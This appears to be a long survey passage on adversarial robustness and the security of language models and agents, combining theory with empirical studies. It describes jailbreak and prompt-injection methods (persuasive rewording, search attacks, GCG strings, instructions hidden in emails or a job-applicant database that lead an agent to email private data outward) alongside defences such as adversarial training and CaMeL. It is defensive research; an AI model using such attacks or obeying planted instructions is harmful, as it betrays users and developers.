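Theorists have mostly studied classifiers, which assign inputs to categories, and attackers who change an input slightly. A classifier resists small changes if its output varies smoothly. The Lipschitz constant is the largest change in output per unit of change in input, so a lower constant means a smoother function.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that smoothness can require a very large model. Suppose there are n training examples, each described by d numbers, and the model has p parameters. If the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

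√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for noise and fit. About n parameters are enough to fit the data, but the constant is then of order √d, or 28 for an image of 784 pixels. Reducing it to about 1 takes roughly nd parameters, which is 784 times as many.

The proof first considers a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Under the theorem's isoperimetry assumption about the data, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs when the input dimension d is large. Its chance of matching n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². L must therefore be at least about √(nd/p).

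Bubeck and Sellke compared this with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They assumed that the images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, which means a robust network would need 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy became high somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimated that a network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained to be robust on ImageNet at the time had at most about 1 billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

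The theorem supports scaling as a way to make robustness possible, but a large enough model can still learn a function that is far from smooth. Even a smooth function offers little protection against an opponent who can change the situation substantially, as the cyclic attacker does in Go. The required model size also depends on the data. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough if the data do not satisfy isoperimetry.

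### What theory says about data and computation

Robustness can also require more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions. One example can be enough to learn a classifier that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary points. If an attacker can shift every coordinate by up to ε, any learning algorithm needs about ε²√d examples to produce a robust classifier, ignoring a logarithmic factor. For a fixed ε, 10,000 dimensions require about ten times as many examples as 100.

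Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training images, but it classified only 47% of new images correctly under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. They also describe a task with binary data in which rounding each input removes most of the need for extra training data, so the gap depends on the problem.

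The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, point out that developers can check whether a prediction stays the same under small changes without knowing the correct answer. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that in some simple models, adding data at first makes robust classifiers fall further behind ordinary ones on unattacked inputs.

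Even with enough data, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task for which a modest number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. An ordinary classifier for the task is easy to learn, but an algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many queries to find the robust one. Such algorithms include gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The task is artificial, so the result does not show that Go or language is equally hard.

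Robust behaviour may also take more computation each time the model is used. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes tasks for which robust classifiers exist, but none that run efficiently. On such tasks, no training method can make a fast model robust.

Computational limits can also help defenders. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs classifiers whose weaknesses exist but are hard for an attacker with limited computing power to find. The designer must build in this cryptographic-style hardness, because ordinary training does not guarantee it.

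### Size and adversarial training in language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied these questions in language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models to classify text, for example as spam or not, and attacked them by adding a short string optimised to cause a mistake. Without adversarial training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not others. When classifying film reviews, the smallest model failed in almost every attack and the largest in less than 20%. When detecting spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

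Adversarial training improved robustness more reliably than scaling alone. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of pooled examples and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. To reach a given level of robustness, larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power.

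Larger models also coped better with attacks that differed slightly from the training examples. They kept most of their protection when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, while smaller models kept less. No model was reliably protected when the string came at the start.

At every model size tested, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders did. If a defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than twice its previous computing power. For example, if the computing power an attacker needed grew with the square root of the defender's, a defender using 100 times as much would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage,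 but they are extrapolating from classifiers far smaller than today's leading models.

Scaling also gives attackers better models. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models, meaning get them to comply with harmful requests. In more than 600 pairings, success rose with the attacker's score on a general knowledge test and dropped sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. Larger models should therefore become harder to break for an attacker whose ability stays fixed, such as a person. But a model that resists today's attackers may become vulnerable when stronger ones appear. Four early Llama models were much more robust than expected from their scores, which Panfilov and colleagues take as evidence that heavy safety training can also delay this vulnerability.

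The link between capability and robustness has been weaker in public competitions. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to violate their instructions, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Robustness correlated little with model size, capability or the amount of reasoning.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as emails. Attack success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a science test was −0.31, which is not statistically significant for so few models. Within the Claude family, more capable models were more robust, but differences between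 families seemed to depend more on training methods.

The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker can expect one success in 200 attempts. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so real attackers would probably need more attempts.

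### More reasoning time

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, which gives them a form of search. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning protects the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini against attacks, without adversarial training for these tests. On tasks with a clear correct answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted, the success rate of many attacks approached zero as reasoning increased.

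They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried them at the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

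More reasoning did not stop attacks, but it roughly doubled the resources they required. It gave little protection against an automated attacker that reworded harmful requests. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, since a reworded request may ask for information that the model is allowed to give. They also found that an attacker could sometimes get a model to reason less, which made it more vulnerable.

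In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on open models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. QwQ-32B then correctly ignored about 75% of inserted instructions, up from about 35%. Refusals of openly harmful requests hardly changed.

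The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that attackers could read the reasoning and counted unsafe text there as a failure. One model's robustness to inserted instructions then fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token has at least a probability q of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe token in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − q)^L.

For q = 0.0001, this is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

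The benefit of extra reasoning also seems to depend on what the model learned in training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attack are closer to the training data, and that it adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust. Reasoning can therefore help a model use what it has learned, but it helps least in the unfamiliar situations where blind spots are most likely.

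### Newer releases can be weaker

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, compared three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model tried each request both with a search that revised the wording in response to the target's replies and with a single persuasive rewording, making 15,652 attempts per target. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

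| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that received a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search: success rate when the model replied | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: success rate when the model replied | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Success rate if one judge is enough | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Success rate if all five judges must agree | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

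The attack success rate roughly halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1, a minor update. Fable 5 did better partly because it more often gave no reply. When the models replied, search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but persuasion still worked far better against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most robust under every judging rule, while the order of the other two depended on how many judges had to agree.

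Franco tested Fable 5.1 later and with a different attacking model, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The study also does not compare models of known sizes, so it is evidence about successive releases and not directly about scale.

An update can remove some weaknesses while introducing or enlarging others, and average success rates don't show this. Requests about exploiting software flaws succeeded in 21.9% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and in none against either Fable model. The success rate of search on child-safety requests also fell, from 10.2% against Fable 5 to 5.5% against Fable 5.1. For psychological manipulation, however, the rate reached 45.6% against Fable 5.1.

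### When a higher attack cost is enough

The clearest progress has been in how much effort attacks take. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies attributes the progress to engineering work on safeguards, since capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

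In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the costs differed more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many requests) costing less than an estimated $14,000.

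Franco's automated attacks nevertheless produced 620 confirmed harmful replies from Fable 5. The two results are compatible because Franco counted individual requests that got through, while FAR.AI looked for a method that worked reliably. An attacker who will accept any single harmful reply may spend far less than one who needs reliable help with a particular task.

A high cost deters an attacker only if it exceeds what the attack will earn before someone blocks it. Suppose finding an attack costs $14,000. If it works once, it is worthwhile only against a very valuable target, but if it works 1,000 times, the cost is $14 per use. Attacks can also work on several models. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44 to 81% of the time. Monitoring and quick repairs can matter as much as the initial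 cost, because they limit how often an attacker can reuse an attack.

Estimates of the resources an attack needs also depend on which attacks testers try, and an untried attack may need fewer. Dziemian and colleagues, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), note that adaptive attacks have easily bypassed defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. A high estimate therefore does not show that a system has no weaknesses, just as failed attacks on a poker program do not show that the program has none.

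## What can be guaranteed for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model reads and writes free text and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a database. The minimax theorem still applies to it in principle. If a message has at most 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^10,000 possible messages. That number is finite, so a two-player zero-sum game with a fixed number of messages has a value and an equilibrium. But no computer can write the game out, and several other conditions that made the poker guarantees exact don't hold.

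| What a guarantee needs | Two-player limit hold'em | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible moves | Fold, call or raise | Any text, plus whatever the tools allow |
| Payoff | Chips | Usually a score from another model |
| Opponents | One | Users, authors of web pages and other agents, in unknown numbers |
| Test of the worst case | Exact best response | Attacks by people and trained models |

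Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals, excludes classical game-theoretic settings unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to language agents.

An agent can still treat everyone it meets as one hostile coalition and secure its maximin payoff. If the payoff counts only harmful replies, this guarantee is easy to achieve and nearly worthless, because the agent can achieve it by refusing every request. A useful guarantee has to limit harm while the agent still does its work.

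### An equilibrium in which every reply is safe

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to play both attacker and defender in a game, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defender's safeguards, and the defender replies. Another model scores the reply −1 if it is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe, with 0 for a plain refusal. The defender is trained to raise the expected score and the attacker to lower it.

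Their theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt. If it gave an unsafe reply to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score would have to be −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium. In a talk on this work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) concluded that the game at least points towards a provably safe model.

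The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a similar training method, points out that if replies can vary, an equilibrium guarantees safety only on average. Suppose there are only two prompts, P and Q, and the best possible reply scores 0 for P and 1 for Q. The attacker always sends P, and the defender refuses it. If the defender received Q, it would give the best reply half the time and an unsafe reply, scoring −1, the other half, for an average of 0. Half the replies to Q would be unsafe, but this is still a Nash equilibrium, because the attacker gains nothing by switching to Q and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to a prompt it never receives.

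Wen and colleagues require the defender's reply to be optimal for every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has some safe reply, such as a refusal, every reply such a defender might give is safe. This follows almost from the definition, since an unsafe reply scores less than a refusal. Finding the best reply to each of 10^10,000 prompts is hard, and Wen and colleagues call computing the exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models.

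### What the theorem assumes

Nothing ensures that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee convergence to one. Their training runs stopped after 200 steps and took about two to four hours on four GPUs.

They also added rewards outside the zero-sum game, such as one for preserving the intent of the original request. To keep the theorem, they treat these rewards as limits on the strategies each side may use. One limit forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, but the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything. The proof therefore needs another permitted defender that is safe on every prompt and still answers the harmless ones. Such a defender may not exist, because people with good and bad intentions can send the same words.

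"Safe" in the theorem means safe according to the judge, so a mistaken judge can make the equilibrium dangerous. If the judge scores a harmful but helpful reply 0.6 and a refusal 0, the optimal defender must prefer the harmful reply. Liu and colleagues found that their models also improved when other judges or predefined labels decided what was harmful, so the gains did not depend only on the judge used in training. But the theorem guarantees actual safety only if the judge makes no errors on prompts that an attacker can find.

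The proof also lets the attacker switch to any prompt, however strange, but a trained attacker exploits only the prompts it happens to try. Removing a model's safety training is not enough to make it a good attacker, according to *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026). In experiments by Liu and colleagues, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, but the attacks were still only as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics from a list of 35. Jaques expects the attacker to cover the whole space of attacks eventually, but these figures do not yet support that.

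### What attacker-defender training has achieved

In the talk, Jaques reported up to 95% fewer harmful outputs, with about 5% more refusals. The 95% is close to a best case. In one test, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 6.3% of plain harmful requests before the change and 0.3% after. Across all the tests of harmful requests, the four models that already had safety training improved by 33 to 45% on average. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Llama's failure rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%.

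Liu and colleagues also used attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and these succeeded about 31% less often on average after the training. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, still succeeded in 62 to 80% of cases, down from 76 to 88%. The training game has only one attacking message and one reply, so even a perfect equilibrium would not cover such conversations.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the game between attacker and defender should not be zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. In the paper's method, AdvGame, the attacker instead tries to make the defender answer harmful requests and deflect harmless ones. The attacker and defender are separate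 models, and a judge picks the better of two replies instead of scoring each one.

The next table gives the success rates of adaptive attacks in the tests, as percentages. PAIR and TAP repeatedly revise a readable prompt, while GCG uses the model's internal calculations to find a string that may not make sense to a person.

| Model | Training | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
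| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AdvGame | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 9.7 |

AdvGame gave much better protection against readable attacks, but GCG, which produces unreadable ones, still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately left unreadable attacks out of the training. A fixed set of attack prompts from the same benchmark succeeded against the AdvGame version of Qwen only 4.7% of the time, so testing with those prompts alone would have made it look safer than it was. AdvGame also reduced the share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that Llama answered, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

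The judge mattered more than the attacker in these experiments. When the judge scored replies one at a time, the success rate of the fixed prompts against Qwen rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. When the attacker learned only the required format and did not improve during training, the rate rose to 5.1%. On another set of prompts, however, it rose from 8.5% to 16.6%.

Even an exact equilibrium of AdvGame would not rule out unsafe replies, because the method penalises the defender for moving away from its starting version. The best reply probabilities under such a penalty are proportional to

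π₀(y | x) · e^(R/β),

where π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of reply y to prompt x, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, set to 0.1. If a safe and an unsafe reply start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the unsafe one is still about 1/22,000 as likely as the safe one. That is rare in ordinary use, but an attacker can repeat a prompt many times.

OpenAI has applied attacker-defender training to its production models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with roughly as much computing power as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an agent reads, and can test an attack on the defender before submitting it. Attackers trained against one defender ended up using a narrow range of attacks, so Wallace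 and colleagues trained theirs against many at once. The double oracle algorithm keeps a list of past strategies for a similar reason.

Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against that model in less than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. On types of attack and task that they kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over half to 89% of attacks, though some grading errors lowered these scores. They describe robustness as "far from solved".

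### Advice that an attacker can also read

A model often cannot tell whether a request comes from a potential victim or a potential attacker. Mattsson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. But it listed such tactics when the user claimed to expect them from a coworker, and an attacker can make the same claim.

The model is a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, with an AI that gives both the same advice. The theorem covers generic games, in which a strategy that mixes k actions never has more than k pure best responses. Small random changes to the payoffs make almost any game generic. In the following example, the defender has two actions and the attacker has three, and the numbers are the defender's payoffs.

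| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose the AI advises the defender to play A a third of the time, which is optimal. The attacker can work out that the defender then earns 2 against a, 2 against b and 4.33 against c, so the attacker should never play c. It should mix a and b so that A and B earn the defender the same amount. If q is the probability of a, this means

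4q = q + 3(1 − q),

so q = 1/2. The attacker has found its own optimal strategy by solving one equation.

In larger games the attacker solves a system of linear equations in the same way. Such systems belong to DET, a class of problems that reduce to calculating a determinant and that many processors can solve very quickly by working in parallel. Finding an optimal strategy without advice is P-hard, so most experts would expect it to lie outside DET. The theorem states that no AI can meet all of these conditions:

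- Its advice lets the defender compute an optimal strategy in every generic game.
- In at least one such game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to compute its own optimal strategy.
- Both sides receive the same advice and everything needed to interpret it.

The attacker must be able to solve every problem the defender can, and every problem in DET. It can then extract the defender's strategy from the advice and calculate its own. If DET equals P, the attacker does not need the advice, so the theorem describes a trade-off only if the two classes differ. Mattsson and colleagues prove a similar result for the game with two targets, where the difficulty is dividing the defender's resources equally. The attacker needs to know only whether an equal division exists, and the recommended deployments reveal this.

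The advice can harm defenders who have not received it or do not follow it. In the example, an attacker who had chosen c would have given them at least 3, but the optimal mix of a and b holds them to 2. The theorem does not show that advice harms a defender who follows it. A defender who plays A a third of the time earns at least 2 on average, even if the attacker has read the same advice. The theorem also covers only perfect advice, so it does not show how much harm an AI could avoid by being slightly less helpful.

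Developers can avoid this problem if they know who receives the advice. In another example by Mattsson and colleagues, an attacker and a defender each search one of two places for a treasure and share it if they choose the same place. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender expects three quarters, but if it tells both, each still expects half. Developers could vet users, encrypt advice for a particular recipient or ask questions that only a real defender could easily answer. An attacker may still imitate a defender if the advice is valuable enough.

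Choosing carefully what to announce publicly can sometimes help the defender without identifying anyone. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In two, only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two, only the attacker's does. Announcing the situation only when the defender's choice matters raises the defender's expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, whereas always announcing it leaves the payoff at 1/2. But finding the best public announcements is NP-hard even for a restricted class of security games.

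Merely knowing whether a model has a defence can also help an attacker choose how to attack it. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models. The attacker prepared altered images on a substitute model and used them against the real one. Against undefended targets on the CIFAR-10 photographs, images prepared on undefended substitutes reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more than those prepared on defended ones. Against defended targets, defended substitutes did better by at least 4.6 points. This is consistent with the safety of an equilibrium strategy, which allows the attacker to know the probability of each defence but not which one is in use, just as a rock-paper-scissors player can safely reveal the probability of each move but not the move itself.

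### Certificates for small changes

Some narrower guarantees do not require anyone to solve a game. Certified robustness guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a distance r of the one it received. One way to obtain such a certificate, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The radius is

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

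where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ a lower bound on the share of the most common answer, p₂ an upper bound on the share of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that allows an attacker to change every value by about 0.0017, less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness levels.

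The certificate covers every attack within the radius, including unknown ones, although with randomised smoothing it has a small chance of being wrong. But it does not show that the answer is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a classifier that gives the same answer to everything would receive a certificate for every input. An input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, which then guarantees that the wrong answer is stable. Attackers who can see certificates can use them to decide where to search.

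Certificates usually cover only small changes to individual input values, not changes such as rotating an image. Methods that track all possible changes exactly through a network need too much time and memory for complex models. Randomised smoothing works with almost any model but has to run it many times for each input. Defining robustness in terms of small changes also fits language poorly, because an attacker who writes a whole web page has no original text to stay close to, and a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction.

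### Restricting what untrusted text can do

Another approach accepts that hidden instructions may fool a model and limits what can happen when they do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates an agent's plan from the data it handles:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and in what order.
2. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted sources.
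3. An interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks security rules before every use of a tool.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a hidden instruction can therefore change a value in the program but cannot add a step to it. This guarantee holds for every possible text and does not depend on a judge or an equilibrium. The interpreter also restricts the real attacker, whereas a poker abstraction restricts only a modelled opponent.

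The guarantee covers the plan but not the accuracy of the data. If the user asks for a summary of a report, an attacker who controls the report can still make the summary false. The security rules have to stop other misuse, such as sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The interpreter also has to work correctly. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that features inherited from Python prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. CaMeL was significantly slower than simpler defences in tests reported in *ToolFence* (2026).

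Agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which a coordinator asked one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague. They hid an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the agent reading the database treated it as data and followed their plans. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The paper shows that, under mild assumptions, any such system with more than one agent and a source of untrusted data has this weakness.

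Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents also completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. The 0.2% rate doesn't show that using CaMeL in each agent is safe, because an attacker who knew about the gap between agents could have targeted it every time.

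### Agreement when some agents fail

A group of agents may have to agree on something, such as whether to approve a payment, even though some of them are faulty or hostile. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that if the parties cannot sign their messages, n of them can be sure of reaching agreement despite f arbitrary faults only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

Three parties cannot guarantee agreement if even one of them may be faulty. Suppose a leader sends a decision to B and C, who then tell each other what they received. B hears "yes" from the leader, but C reports hearing "no". If C is lying, B must follow the honest leader and choose "yes". The leader may instead have sent them different messages, but B cannot tell the two cases apart, so it must choose "yes" in both. If the leader did send different messages, C must choose "no" by the same reasoning, and two honest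 parties disagree. With a fourth party, each of the three recipients can compare three reports and follow the majority. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit if messages arrive within a known time, because C can no longer misreport what the leader sent.

By this rule, ten agents can tolerate three faults. If each fails independently 1% of the time, four or more fail together only about twice in a million cases. But ten copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses. If one kind of input makes the model fail and appears in 1% of cases, all ten copies may fail in those cases, about 5,000 times as often as four or more independent agents would. An attacker can also send such an input deliberately. Even if it made each copy fail only half the time, independently of the others, at least four of the ten would fail in 83% of attempts.

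Using different models helps only if their weaknesses differ. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks on one defender did not always work on eight others. But in the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks often carried over from one model to another.

The rule also assumes that the group knows how many faulty members it might have. In an open network, one attacker can run as many agents as it can afford. Seventy honest agents can tolerate 34 hostile ones, but a 35th breaks the guarantee. Signatures do not prevent this, because every copy can have its own valid signature. Schmidt Sciences therefore wants researchers to find ways to identify agents and control which ones may join a network.
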